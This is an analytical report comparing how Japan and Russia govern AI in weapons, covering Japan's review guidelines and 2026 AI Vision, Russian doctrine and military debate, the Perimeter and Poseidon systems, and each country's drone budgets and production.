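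A version that passed would then have to meet the technical review's seven requirements. The ministry explains these only through general questions, so the table lists what might satisfy them.

| Requirement | Drone that needs approval | Drone that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Clear human responsibility | The operator sees the target long enough to judge it and answers for the approval | The commander answers for the area, time and target type, and an operator can intervene |
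| Operators' understanding | Training against approving by habit | Training to foresee, before launch, where recognition will fail |
| Fairness of data | Training pictures include local fishing boats and ferries | The same, with a lower tolerance for error |
| Verifiability and transparency | Records of the data and algorithms, and a named person accountable for them | The same |
| Reliability and validity | Tests in fog, glare and high waves | The same tests, repeated with the link jammed |
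| Safety | The drone abandons the attack if the link fails | The drone disarms itself outside its area or after a set time |
| Compliance with law | Measures that keep operators within the law and internal rules | The same limits, fixed in software before launch |

The first requirement is the hardest to meet for the drone that attacks without approval. Reviewers must ask whether the operator can step in at an appropriate time and to an appropriate degree. A stop button meets this requirement while the radio link is clear, but if the link were jammed, the drone would continue and the operator could not stop it. The ministry has not set a minimum time for the operator to react or required the link to work throughout an attack, so reviewers decide what counts as "appropriate" for each project.

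### Purchases, upgrades and operations

If the ministry bought the same drone ready-made from a foreign company, none of the three steps would apply, because there would be no development project to review. The drone would still have to be legal. The ministry promises in the guidelines not to introduce equipment that international or Japanese law forbids, and Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, to which Japan is a party, requires a state to check the legality of any new weapon it acquires. But Japan's refusal of fully autonomous lethal weapons is a policy rather than a law. Buying such a weapon would contradict Japan's stated view that no country should develop or use one, yet the guidelines contain no step at which an official would have to stop the purchase.

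The guidelines also cover equipment only until it enters service. The last technical review comes before that point, and the units that use the equipment then take over managing its risks. In the example, the ministry could develop the drone that needs approval, pass every review and field it, and a later software update could remove the approval step. The guidelines would not require another review unless the ministry treated the update as a new development project.

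The word "lethal" leaves another gap. A drone that attacks only uncrewed boats may never endanger a person, so the policy refusal would not cover it even if nobody could intervene. Such a case is plausible. *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Defense, illustrates the ministry's research with a planned system of ground robots whose roles include carrying supplies and patients and destroying enemy ground robots. Such a system would still need the legal and policy review, because its AI could affect a destructive function.

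The same summary also gives as examples an uncrewed combat support boat, a long-endurance underwater vehicle and AI for drones. The underwater project was due to end in fiscal 2024, before the guidelines existed. The boat project had a start date of 2024, and the drone project 2022. Only the ground robots, with a start date of fiscal 2025, could have gone through the whole sequence. The ministry promised to consider a response case by case for projects already under way, so the first years of the guidelines are a weak test of whether reviewers will refuse anything.

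### Officials who review their own ministry

Both review meetings are internal, and the people who review a weapon work for the same ministry as those who want to build it. The ministry plans to consult outside specialists in the technical review when it needs their knowledge, but it has not given them a vote. The guidelines do not require it to publish its results or reasons. A reviewer who doubts a favoured project has to oppose colleagues without support from an independent body or an informed public.

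The ministry divides the work as a safeguard. The project office has to defend its plan before other officials, including legal experts, and specialists then have several chances to find faults during technical reviews. This should catch honest mistakes and careless designs. It gives less protection when senior officials badly want a weapon, because the people who interpret "appropriate" answer to them.

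Reviewers also depend on companies for information. They cannot judge a recognition system from its code alone, because its behavior comes largely from the training data, which a contractor may regard as a trade secret. The ministry therefore requires records of the data, methods and algorithms so that they can be checked later, and a named person who is accountable for them and who may, if necessary, be at the company. The guidelines set no penalty for a contractor that withholds information. The ministry could require disclosure in its contracts, and a company that wanted the next order would have a reason to comply, but the ministry has little leverage where only one supplier has the technology.

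### The revision of November 2026

On 27 November 2026 the ministry published its Defense AI Vision, which revises the 2024 policy. The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026) reports that the ministry strengthened its wording on the role of humans, from requiring their involvement to making them bear "ultimate command and responsibility".

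The Japanese Defense Ministry's new AI guidelines set out five principles, according to 日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」* (2026). They cover human judgment and responsibility, lawful use, safety and accountability, Japan's ability to keep using the technology and data it needs, and quick adoption. Under the first, people must set the AI's purpose and the limits of its authority, monitor it, and be able to intervene when necessary. The ministry also wants training against automation bias, so that personnel compare an AI's suggestion with other information before acting on it.

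The new wording is firmer about responsibility but may be looser about approval. The ministry describes a shift from merely checking the AI's output to defining its task, supervising it according to the use and the risk, and stepping in when necessary. This description fits both an operator who approves each attack and one who watches several drones, ready to stop them. The change is sensible for software that carries out long chains of office tasks, where checking every output would defeat the purpose, but applied to weapons it could make it easier to justify the coastal drone that attacks without approval.

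The Vision also repeats Japan's statement that it has no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons beyond human involvement. That statement declares an intention about development and still does not settle whether Japan could buy such weapons. The ministry has gone further than before on operations, and now calls for monitoring in service, periodic reassessment, checks when software changes, and a way to return to an earlier version. If officials turn these principles into procedures, an update that removed the approval step from the coastal drone would no longer escape review.

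The ministry has left those procedures, along with budgets and deadlines, to an implementation plan. The plan is also meant to deal with jamming, and the ministry intends to study other ways to continue an unmanned mission when communications fail. If an armed drone loses contact, for example, it could be allowed to attack on its own, or a crewed aircraft could be sent instead. Japan's choice between such options will be better evidence of its restraint than the general principle is.

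小島 (2026), in *防衛省はなぜAI活用を急ぐのか*, reads the 2024 policy as somewhat cautious and the Vision as a more active commitment to AI. He links the change to AI-driven cyberattacks and the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, and quotes the ministry's argument that a shrinking, aging country must get more from limited people, time and money. The ministry cites population consistently in its documents from 2024 to 2026, so population cannot easily explain the change in tone between them, and the wars are a more likely explanation.

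Other documents from 2026 support that reading. Jiji Press' *Japan Sees Urgent Need to Prepare for New Ways of Warfare* (2026) reports that Japan's Ministry of Defense, in its August white paper, pointed to large attacks in Ukraine that combined cheap unmanned equipment with conventional missiles. Robson and Kusumoto (2026) report that the ministry also planned closer partnerships with technology companies and startups. Later that month, in its budget request for fiscal 2027, *令和９年度概算要求の概要* (2026), the ministry listed AI first among nine priorities and proposed to transform the country's defences within five years.

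The government plans to revise its three main national security documents, which date from December 2022, by the end of 2026. Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026) describes an analysis meant to inform the revision, in which the ministry studied the conflict between Iran and the American and Israeli forces. The ministry concluded that the Self-Defense Forces must not fall behind the speed of American military decisions, which is close to what the alliance explanation predicts. In the Vision, the ministry rejects command and control in which AI makes the decisions and wants AI to help people decide faster. But an officer who has to keep pace with American targeting will have less time to compare the software's suggestion with other information, and the ministry has not yet set a minimum time for this.

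## Russian doctrine and military writing on autonomy

Russia adopted a concept for AI in weapons in July 2022, three years before Japan's guidelines, but outsiders know its content mostly from summaries. Russian officials say publicly that the commander who sends a weapon on a mission is responsible for what it does, and that each state decides for itself how people control the weapon. They say much less than Japan's defense ministry about how they review a weapon before building it.

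### What is public

The 2022 concept covers how the armed forces develop and use weapons with AI. Zysk wrote in 2023 that it appeared to be classified. *No New Rules Needed* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, describes the concept as internal guidelines on human accountability but doesn't quote it. Bendett's *Russian military debates AI development and use* (2023) mentions a public ministry document of March 2023 that keeps many military uses of AI under human control. Bendett doesn't give its title, so the document may be a public version of the concept or a separate text.

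Russia's national AI strategy, which Putin signed in October 2019, is public and deals mostly with civilian research, education and industry. The state-owned bank Sberbank helped to draft it. According to Zysk, the strategy also aims to recruit talent for the armed forces and security services, and acknowledges that Russia lags behind the United States and China. It called for ethical norms on how people and AI interact, but the code that followed in 2021 is voluntary and does not cover military uses.

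Putin revised the strategy in 2024. Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, cite that year's presidential decree for the view that AI is essential to Russia's technological independence and sovereignty. An official, Sekretarev, told the state news agency TASS that the strategy makes AI a main direction for developing arms, which goes further than Zysk's summary of the 2019 text. On 26 November 2026 Putin, speaking about AI in general, called for another update to cover the years to 2036 and for rules on what AI agents may not do without human control (Luan, 2026, *普京：俄需更新2036年前人工智能国家战略*). Security officials will probably help shape any such rules, because the presidential AI commission that Putin created in February 2026 includes the defence minister and the head of the FSB, the domestic security service (Meduza, 2026).

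Putin was more direct about military uses in April 2025, when he spoke to the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversees arms production. According to the Kremlin's transcript, *Meeting of the Military-Industrial Commission* (2025), he asked for more Russian software and AI in automated battle command systems and predicted "huge advantages on the battlefield" for whoever uses the technology first. In the published part of the speech, he did not discuss who should approve an attack. He also wanted the army to rewrite its combat manuals, from the squad up to the combined-arms army, in light of the fighting in Ukraine. If wartime need drives Russian policy, we would expect doctrine to follow practice like this.

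Other officials have insisted in principle that humans will make the decisions, but have been vague about how this applies to particular programmes. In August 2023 Alexander Osadchuk, who headed the Defence Ministry's innovation directorate, told TASS that AI would never have the right to use weapons, though it could help with identification and advise on decisions. In November 2026 the ministry announced that it was introducing AI for battlefield decisions and testing some of it in combat (RIA Novosti (2026), in *В Минобороны рассказали о боевой апробации ИИ для принятия решений*). The Russian wording leaves open whether an officer or the software decides. The defence minister, Andrei Belousov, had said in June that the ministry was also putting AI into air defence, with results due by November, according to RT (2026), in *Белоусов заявил об активном внедрении ИИ в системы ПВО*. Keeping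 the decision to fire with a human will be hardest in air defence, because a crew may have only seconds to react to an incoming missile.

### The commander answers, the state chooses the controls

Russian diplomats have set out the main idea more fully than the ministry has. In a 2025 paper for the UN, Russia places responsibility on the official who assigns the weapon its mission and orders its use. That official must understand how the weapon works and judge whether using it makes sense. Control can be indirect, through limits on target types, area and duration, tests in realistic conditions, trained crews, a way to switch the weapon off, or simply a more reliable weapon.

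A Russian commander could set the coastal drone in the earlier example to attack any landing craft it recognizes, but no other targets, within a small area and for thirty minutes of flight. He could also choose a well-tested model and a trained crew. He would then have used several of the listed methods without approving any individual attack. Under the Russian paper, "a human operator or the upper-level control system" should also be able to intervene, but the upper-level control system could be another computer.

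There is a reasonable case for this approach. An artillery officer can't call back a shell, yet the law still holds him responsible for where he aimed it. But he knows what he is aiming at, so the comparison is weaker for a drone that picks its own targets. If the drone's software mistakes a ferry for a landing craft, the officer who launched it may not have intended the attack or had reason to foresee it, and a court would struggle to convict him. Responsibility also protects civilians only where someone enforces it. The Lieber Institute points to Russian forces hunting civilians with drones that operators fully control until impact through a fibre-optic cable.

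The table compares this position with Japan's guidelines of June 2025.

| Question | Japan's guidelines | Russia's public position |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for an attack? | People within a responsible chain of command | The official who assigns the mission and orders the weapon's use |
| Who decides how much control is enough? | Ministry reviewers, project by project | The state, by methods it chooses |
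| When does the legal check happen? | Before a project starts | During study, development or acquisition |
| What happens if a weapon fails? | The ministry cancels the project | Not specified |
| What can outsiders see? | The steps and questions, but not necessarily the results | General principles |

Russia accepts that states must review new weapons under Article 36, but stresses that the article does not prescribe how to conduct a review or oblige a state to share the result (Russian Federation, 2026). Japan's reviewers need not publish their findings either, but a Japanese legislator can ask whether a particular drone went through the legal and policy review, and a minister has to answer. Russia has published no review steps that a critic could ask about.

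### The debate in military journals

Russian officers and defence researchers debate AI in journals such as *Military Thought*, which the General Staff publishes. Puranen and Kukkola collected articles from 2014 to October 2024, sorted their references to AI by theme and identified seven shared assumptions. They caution that such debates do not fully match how the defence ministry prepares for war, so the articles are better evidence of what officers find plausible than of what the army will field.

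Russian military writers most often hope that AI will speed up command. Soviet engineers built automated command systems that followed fixed rules. Russian writers call this "automation" and distinguish it from "intellectualization", in which software learns from data and adapts. Zysk gives the P-700 Granit, a Soviet anti-ship missile with an on-board computer, as one example of automation. In the journals, supporters expect learning software to give commanders a faster and more accurate picture of the battle and to cope with incomplete information. Puranen and Kukkola found claims that AI could make weapons five to fifteen times more effective, but they report no measurement behind these figures, and the range is too wide to be of much use for planning.

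The writers also expect robots to reduce casualties and to replace expensive platforms and specialists. In an interview that Zysk cites, Vasily Yelistratov, who headed the ministry's AI department, described its task as saving people's lives with intelligent machines. Saving lives is more prominent in these accounts than saving labour, as one would expect of a country that can conscript. But the journal authors thought autonomous combat robots would take ten to fifteen years to develop. Remotely controlled machines could protect soldiers much sooner.

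Doubts about the software centre on its training. Bendett reports an argument from within the ministry that a neural network learns only from official manuals and examples that experts choose, so it would reproduce textbook solutions and miss the risky, inventive ones that a good commander finds under pressure. On this view, a lifetime of human experience "does not fit into any computer program in principle". The concern about training data is sound, since a system trained on past battles may fail when the enemy changes tactics. The argument about human experience is weaker, because software can beat a commander at a narrow task, such as spotting a tank, without copying everything he knows.

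The writers also raise moral objections, but these do not lead them to reject military AI. Buravlev and Vetoshkin (2024) argue in *Искусственный интеллект: сущность, принципы работы, области применения* that AI cannot replace the human intellect, which has a moral side as well as a capacity to learn. But Puranen and Kukkola cite them among those who regard military AI as essential because falling behind would threaten Russia's security.

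Officers may fear losing their authority, but this is harder to show. According to Bendett, some writers expect robots to make decisions while people mainly monitor the battle, check those decisions and oversee attack orders. An officer could easily dislike that prospect. Russian authors also seldom endorse merging human and machine command, which many Chinese authors expect, and say little about how AI would change military organization. But their published objections concern the quality of the software. An officer worried about his own position would have good reason to write about quality instead, so the articles do not establish whether self-interest is a motive.

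The hope that Zysk describes, of using AI to offset Western strength, is mostly implicit in the journals. Puranen and Kukkola report that Russian authors seldom explicitly call AI an asymmetric response, meaning a cheap way to cancel out an expensive advantage. The two researchers infer the idea from how these authors treat AI, as both a decisive opportunity and a serious threat. They also found that Russian writers were more inclined than Chinese writers to see the threat. This still supports the weakness explanation, though fear of what the United States might do with AI seems to matter at least as much as a plan to overtake it.

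### From one command system to separate programs

*How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a study by Kateryna Bondar for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Russia's attempts to speed up military command. Since the early 2000s the Defence Ministry has worked toward a single automated system to connect sensors, headquarters and weapons at every level. It began by setting standards for terminology, equipment and data, and in 2013 it adopted a Russian operating system, Astra Linux, for its command software. A tactical version of the system reached production by 2018, but units reported unreliable data links and poor resistance to jamming.

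Bondar blames the delay more on organization than on technology. The ministry relied on Soviet-era state institutes that were good at building missiles but poor at software. They gathered requirements through paper questionnaires, and design work often began before the answers were complete. Sanctions on chips cannot explain this part of the delay well, because gathering requirements does not depend on imported electronics. Adamsky found that a similar gap between theory and equipment existed in the 1970s.

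The war shifted effort to smaller software programs for specific tasks. Volunteers and civilian engineers wrote many of them, and the army adopted those that worked. The most developed is Glaz/Groza, which connects drones to artillery. A drone operator centres the crosshair on a target and marks it with one click. The Glaz app calculates the coordinates from the drone's flight data and sends them to a tablet running Groza, which works out how to aim the gun. A fire direction officer sends the order to the gun crew. When the first shell lands, the drone operator marks the impact and Groza corrects the aim.

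CSIS reports that Glaz/Groza cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes. The gain matters most against moving targets, because a truck travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers only 2.5 kilometres in five minutes. Glaz/Groza isn't an autonomous weapon system, because people still choose the target and order the fire, while the software does the map work and arithmetic.

The defence ministry still seeks central control, but it now focuses on the tasks that matter most in Ukraine rather than on the whole armed forces. In August 2025 Belousov announced Svod, a system to give units a shared picture of the battlefield, and in September the ministry convened a council to develop a single system for managing drone missions. By early 2025 Russian military scholars admitted that their army was one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in software of this kind. Russian strategists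 write mainly about the United States and NATO, but here they were trying to catch up with Ukraine. This suggests that wartime need explains the effort better than older fears of the West do.

In official Russian plans, AI forecasts losses and the pace of an advance, and suggests courses of action to a commander, who decides. The technology is least ready for that role. Russian specialists rate their image and signal recognition at six to nine on a nine-point scale of technical readiness, and their language software at one to three. Commanders spend more than 55% of their planning time on documents, so language software that halved this work would cut a ten-hour planning cycle to a little over seven hours. Until that software improves, the military can get faster results by using AI to recognize targets, including on drones, than by using it to help headquarters.

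Since 2025 the ministry has also stored drone footage together with flight data, the effects of strikes and each operator's personal number, partly to train AI. These records come from software that now leaves the choice of target to a person, but a later drone could learn from them to choose for itself.

### Perimeter and Poseidon

Nuclear forces are a demanding test of the weakness explanation, because a country that fears losing its ability to retaliate has an especially strong reason to automate decisions. The Soviet Union had to decide whether to do so when it built Perimeter, a system for ordering nuclear retaliation after an attack had killed Soviet leaders. Perimeter entered service in 1985. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who worked on it, and from the journalist David Hoffman, who described it in *The Dead Hand* (2009).

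In their accounts, Perimeter stays dormant until the high command activates it in a crisis. It then monitors light, radiation, ground shocks and air pressure for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and checks whether its links to the General Staff still work. If it detects explosions and the links have failed, authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They can fire command rockets, which fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

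People therefore decide at two points, when leaders activate the system and when the bunker officers launch the rockets. It is less clear whether those officers may refuse once the conditions are met. Hoffman reports that the designers considered a fully automatic version without the officers, but that the Soviet Union did not build it. Perimeter automates the detection of an attack and the transfer of authority, but not the choice of targets, which planners assign to the missiles in advance.

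Soviet leaders feared that American missiles launched from nearby submarines or from West Germany could destroy Moscow within minutes. This was a specific vulnerability rather than general inferiority, since by the late 1970s the Soviet nuclear arsenal roughly matched the American one. Yarynich argued that the Perimeter retaliation system also made a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who trusted it to retaliate could wait to see whether a warning was false instead of firing before the missiles arrived. The Soviet government kept the system secret, which fits this purpose better than deterrence, since a system can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about it.

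Perimeter supports only part of the weakness explanation. Vulnerability explains why the Soviet Union automated this link in its command system, but the United States had its own rockets for broadcasting launch orders from 1967 to 1991, so the idea did not require Soviet weakness. Soviet leaders also kept officers in the sequence, even with national survival at stake. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. The fear behind it also persists. Puranen and Kukkola found Russian authors worrying that AI could enable a disarming strike or one that kills the leadership.

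Poseidon is a large, uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead. Putin presented it in March 2018 among several weapons meant to get past American missile defences. The United States had been free to expand those defences since 2002, when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Belgorod, a submarine adapted to carry Poseidon, joined the navy in 2022. In October 2025 Putin said that a submarine had launched the torpedo in a test and that the torpedo's reactor had run for a time. Its range, speed and depth are much less certain, and published estimates of its warhead run from about two megatons to a hundred.

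Poseidon's autonomy is also uncertain. Ordinary radio signals barely penetrate seawater, so a torpedo crossing 8,000 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour would have to navigate for more than three days with little or no contact. If the crew chose a particular port as the target, Poseidon would still not be an autonomous weapon system, any more than a cruise missile is. Putin also spoke of using it against aircraft carrier groups. Because these move, Poseidon would need to find and recognize its target or receive an updated position, and the Russian government has not explained how it would do either. Russia's weakness against American missile defences is a good explanation for why it wanted the weapon, but Poseidon has to navigate alone because it travels under water.

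Russia's armaments programme for 2027–2036 provides for wide use of AI and lists strategic nuclear forces among its priorities, according to TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems*. The announcement does not link AI to the nuclear forces, where its uses could range from predicting when a missile needs maintenance to advising on a launch.

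## What each country buys and builds

For fiscal 2027, Japan's Ministry of Defense wants to spend far more on large surveillance aircraft than on attack drones. Russian workshops and factories concentrate on small, cheap drones that fly into their targets. Budgets, prices and production targets are good evidence of what each government thinks it needs, but they rarely show who will approve an attack.

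### Japan's drone budgets since 2022

In its buildup plan of December 2022, the Japanese government set aside about ¥1 trillion for unmanned systems over five fiscal years, or 2.3% of a ¥43.5 trillion programme. The contract values below come from *Progress and Budget in Fundamental Reinforcement of Defense Capabilities* (2026), by Japan's Ministry of Defense.

| Fiscal year | Contracts for unmanned systems | Share of all buildup contracts |
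|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ¥179 billion | 2.0% |
| 2024 | ¥115 billion | 1.2% |
| 2025 | ¥111 billion | 1.3% |
| 2026 | ¥277 billion | 3.4% |

Japan's drone contracts fell for two years while forces in Ukraine were showing what drones could do, then rose two and a half times in 2026. The defence ministry says that new technology and earlier trials now let it acquire many drones quickly. One would expect a country that is learning from a war without fighting in it to run trials before placing large orders. Drones are still a small item. In 2026 the ministry budgeted ¥973 billion for long-range missiles, three and a half times as much as for drones.

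Japan's Defense Ministry requested a total of ¥8,890.8 billion for fiscal 2027, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Eyes Record 8.9-T.-Yen Budget for FY 2027*. The ministry left many amounts open until the government revises its security documents, so the final budget could reach about ¥10 trillion, according to Xinhua's *Japan's defense ministry to request record-high budget for FY2027* (2026), which cites Kyodo.

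Japan's Ministry of Defense priced seven unmanned items at a total of ¥369 billion. Seventeen MQ-9B aircraft account for ¥292 billion, more than the entire unmanned budget for 2026. The MQ-9B is a large American drone that can patrol the sea for many hours, controlled by a crew on the ground. The ministry lists it under defence of the Pacific, where Chinese aircraft carriers made five trips in 2025, up from two in 2022, and their aircraft took off or landed about 1,460 times, up from 320. China's navy therefore explains Japan's largest drone purchase better than the labour shortage does, especially as the ministry also wants to pay contractors to train MQ-9B operators and mechanics.

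Small attack drones get ¥36.3 billion and interceptors ¥7.6 billion, together 12% of the stated total. Their share could rise because the open items include ship-launched attack drones and a cheap long-range drone for use alongside missiles.

Japan Today's *Japan mulls 52,000 unmanned systems target in 5-year defense buildup*, a Kyodo story based on unnamed sources, describes a preliminary draft of Japan's next five-year defence plan. The draft includes 52,000 unmanned systems from fiscal 2027 and about ¥7 trillion for these systems and AI, six times the amount in the current plan. Senior officials have said that total defence spending could reach ¥70–80 trillion over the period, so unmanned systems and AI would take 9–10% of it.

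Of about 50,000 aircraft in the draft, about 10,000 would fly long distances to attack targets on land, and only about 1,300 would be designed specifically for defence against ships. The ministry already describes drones as part of its ability to strike back at enemy territory. If the cabinet adopts these numbers, the claim that antimilitarism confines Japan to defensive drones will be hard to support.

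### SHIELD, the coastal defence programme

SHIELD (Synchronized, Hybrid, Integrated and Enhanced Littoral Defense) is Japan's plan to use large numbers of inexpensive aerial, surface and underwater drones to stop an invasion. The defense ministry requested ¥128.7 billion for it in August 2025 (The Diplomat, 2025) and received ¥100.1 billion in the fiscal 2026 budget. The ministry wants SHIELD in place during fiscal 2027, which ends in March 2028.

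Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes Mass Drone Use for Coastal Defense* (2026) puts the total at thousands of drones and notes that many issues remain unresolved. The Strategist's *Japan is pushing hard on autonomous weapons* reports that, for now, the ministry intends to use them among the southern islands closer to Taiwan.

| Type | Service | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Modular drone | Army | Short-range intelligence |
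| Small attack drone, Type I | Army | Short-range attacks on vehicles |
| Small attack drone, Type II | Army | Medium-range attacks on ships |
| Small attack drone, Type III | Army | Long-range attacks on ships |
| Ship-launched drone | Navy | Attacks on ships |
| Small ship-based drone | Navy | Surveillance and attacks on ships |
| Anti-ship drone | Air force | Long-range attacks on ships |
| Radar site defence drone | Air force | Defence against drones and other air threats |
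| Small uncrewed boat | Army and navy | Attacks on ships |
| Small underwater vehicle | Army | Intelligence on ships |

These ranges imply several layers of defence. Long-range drones would attack an invasion fleet far out at sea, medium-range drones and uncrewed boats would attack the ships that got closer, and Type I drones would attack the vehicles that landed. The ministry presents this as an asymmetrical defence, in which cheap drones would wear down an enemy's expensive ships and aircraft. One would expect this of a state trying to offset a stronger rival.

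Seven of the ten types can attack ships or vehicles. The journalist Corey Lee Bell quotes a Chinese army newspaper that called SHIELD "in reality a spear", but an anti-ship drone on a Japanese island is useful mainly against ships that come near it. If antimilitarism governed these purchases, the ministry should have started with unarmed and purely defensive drones. It did receive surveillance drones first, in March 2025, but this is weak evidence for a cultural explanation. Surveillance drones are easier to buy because they don't need a warhead, and the army had already asked companies for proposals on attack drones in April 2023, four months after the buildup plan.

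Naval News' *Japan requests largest-ever defense budget for fiscal year 2026* reports that officials expected to buy existing models, mainly from foreign manufacturers. The ministry did not name the winner of the Type I contract in May 2026, but Australian Defence Magazine identified it as the Drone40, made by the Australian company DefendTex. For the small ship-based drone, the ministry chose the V-BAT from the American company Shield AI, at about ¥600 million each, according to the news site DRONE.jp. Foreign models bought ready-made don't go through the reviews in the 2025 guidelines.

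Terra Drone, a Japanese company, won a ¥115 million contract for 300 modular drones, which Nishanth P and Sankar report are for training in *Japan's FY 2027 defence budget request targets AI, unmanned, stand-off capabilities*. The drones cost about ¥383,000 ($2,400) each, so one V-BAT costs as much as 1,500 of them. A drone total therefore means little without a breakdown by type.

The ministry has become much faster at choosing drones. It took more than three years to choose a winner after first requesting Type I proposals. In 2026 it began trials of four interceptor drones on 15 July and selected Terra Drone's B1 on 25 August, less than six weeks later, according to the news site Unmanned Airspace. The B1 is designed to stop long-range attack drones such as the Iranian Shahed, and the company planned to begin deliveries to the navy in September.

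*Japan doubled defense spending to counter China* (Yamaguchi, 2026) cites experts who doubt that Japan can easily build fully domestic drones, because Chinese imports dominate its commercial drone market. In a war with China, Japan could lose access to the parts it needed to replace destroyed drones.

### How much autonomy Japan asks for

The ministry says it is buying unmanned systems because they are cheap and quick to acquire, can work in dangerous places, and require less training to use. These reasons apply equally to a drone that a person steers by video.

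In its announcement of the Type I selection, Japan's Ministry of Defense described a drone for finding and identifying vehicles from the air and dealing with them quickly. The ministry did not say whether software or an operator watching a screen would find and identify the vehicles, or who would approve an attack. It also withheld the cost of the munitions, because outsiders could use the figure to estimate how many it holds.

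The targets include people. Bell reports that in July 2023 the army wanted the Type I to be able to stop infantry without armour or vehicles. In its fiscal 2027 request, the ministry describes small attack drones that loiter and then quickly destroy personnel and vehicles. If such a drone selected its own targets, Japan's policy against fully autonomous lethal weapons could apply.

In October 2025, Japan's defence ministry asked industry for armed naval drones that need no runway and use radio detection, image recognition or lasers, according to Defence Blog's *Japan opens bids for naval strike drones*. That wording would cover a drone that uses image recognition to stay on a ship an operator has marked, as well as one that uses it to choose a ship for itself.

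The ministry also budgeted ¥2.3 billion in 2026 to test simultaneous control of different kinds of unmanned systems, which could let one operator supervise several drones. Communications performance was one of the ministry's criteria for selecting the V-BAT. This suggests that it expects operators to stay in contact with the drone, though any surveillance drone needs a good link to send back its pictures.

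The fiscal 2027 request explicitly describes autonomous judgment for only one drone, a companion for Japan's next fighter aircraft. The ministry wants ¥9.7 billion for it, double the 2026 amount. Its listed functions are deception and electronic warfare, such as jamming, rather than attacks with explosives. The ministry may find it easier to promise autonomy where a mistake would not directly kill anyone.

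Japan's defense ministry is researching a module for launching long-range missiles from an uncrewed underwater vehicle, but has not yet given a cost for the work. Like Russia's Poseidon, the vehicle would have little radio contact under water, so it would have to surface, raise an antenna or use some other link to receive an order to fire. The ministry has not explained which method it intends to use, or whether the vehicle could ever launch without an order.

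### Keeping pace with American forces

In an analysis of the Iran war presented on 4 September 2026, the ministry found that the American military was using AI to select targets and means of attack, which sped up decisions and greatly improved efficiency, Jiji Press reports. Iran was responding with large numbers of drones and by closing the Strait of Hormuz. An official warned that Japan and the United States would struggle to work together if the Self-Defense Forces couldn't keep up. The ministry called for using AI as fully as possible, with humans still involved.

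Suppose an American headquarters passes on the position of a ship that will move out of reach in ten minutes. If Japanese staff need twenty minutes to check the target and assign a missile, the Americans will have to attack without them or let the ship go.

Jiji's report is good evidence that the alliance influences what Japanese officials want, since they gave the need to cooperate with American forces as a reason for adopting AI. It is weaker evidence of American pressure, because it does not say that anyone in Washington made a demand. The ministry was also preparing new security documents and seeking more money, and a warning about falling behind an ally is a useful argument at such a time.

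The timing is another reason for caution. Four days before presenting the analysis, the ministry requested a system to help its joint headquarters select targets. Officials may have known the findings by then, but they may equally have used the Iran war to support a purchase they already wanted. The ministry plans to start with existing foreign technology, and Yamaguchi reports that American AI is one option. If Japan chose an American system because it connected with American headquarters, that would greatly strengthen the case for the alliance explanation.

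Japan's alliance with the United States explains only some of its drone purchases. The MQ-9B and the V-BAT are American, but the Type I is Australian and Terra Drone is Japanese. Turkey's Bayraktar TB2S and Israel's Heron Mk II are the leading candidates for a ¥11.1 billion purchase of five long-range surveillance drones, according to Defence Blog's *Japan buys drones to replace Apache fleet*. The alliance seems to matter more for command software and expensive aircraft than for cheap attack drones. An argument about the speed of headquarters also does not settle whether a drone should attack without approval.

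### Russian targets and output

*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar's second study of Russian military AI, published by CSIS, lists the government's targets. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second.

| Measure | Starting point | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Drones built each year | Not given | About 130,000 by 2030 and 350,000 by 2035 |
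| National computing capacity | 0.073 exaflop | 1 exaflop by 2030 |
| AI graduates each year | 3,048 in 2022 | 15,500 by 2030 |
| Demand for drone specialists | Not given | Nearly 1 million by 2030 |
| Companies' yearly investment in AI | 123 billion rubles | 850 billion rubles by 2030 |

Putin told the Military-Industrial Commission in April 2025 that Russia's armed forces had received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, including about 4,000 first-person-view drones a day, which are small drones that an operator steers through a video headset. His total is over eleven times the drone target for 2030, but this does not show that Russia has beaten its plan, because the target comes from a draft strategy for unmanned aviation in general and Bondar takes it to mean large aircraft.

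Putin also had reason to impress his audience, and no independent count of total production exists. Launches of individual models give a partial check. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 attack drones in September 2025, a rate of about 26,000 a year.

The other targets are also easier to announce than to verify. One would require Russia to increase its computing capacity almost fourteenfold. Missing it would slow the training of new software but would not stop drones already in service, which run finished software on their own chips.

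The government expects most of the million drone specialists to be operators, technicians and other applied workers, with engineers and programmers in the minority. Many would work in civilian jobs, but a government that expected drones to operate without people soon would have less reason to train so many.

### From volunteer workshops to the Unmanned Systems Forces

Civilian engineers and volunteers designed the Molniya in small workshops outside the official arms industry. They used foam, plywood and commercial electronics, and troops at the front told them what worked. Reports of the Molniya's use in battle began in May 2024. The government then paid to expand production and put a company called Sudoplatov in charge. The defence minister, Andrei Belousov, has said he is satisfied with this decentralized, "garage-level" work.

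The first version of the Molniya cost about $300, and one with better optics and a satellite link costs around $5,000. The Lancet, an established Russian loitering munition, costs about $50,000. Russian forces launched about 400 Lancets in September 2025, worth about $20 million. Even at $5,000 each, that month's 2,200 Molniyas would have cost $11 million.

Every version of the Molniya drone now in mass production has simple machine vision. The operator marks a target, and the software follows a moving shape that stands out from its background. If jamming cuts the link, the drone continues to the target. The software does not identify the shape, so it may not distinguish a tank from a tractor. Because the operator has already chosen the target, the Molniya is not an autonomous weapon system under the definition used in Geneva.

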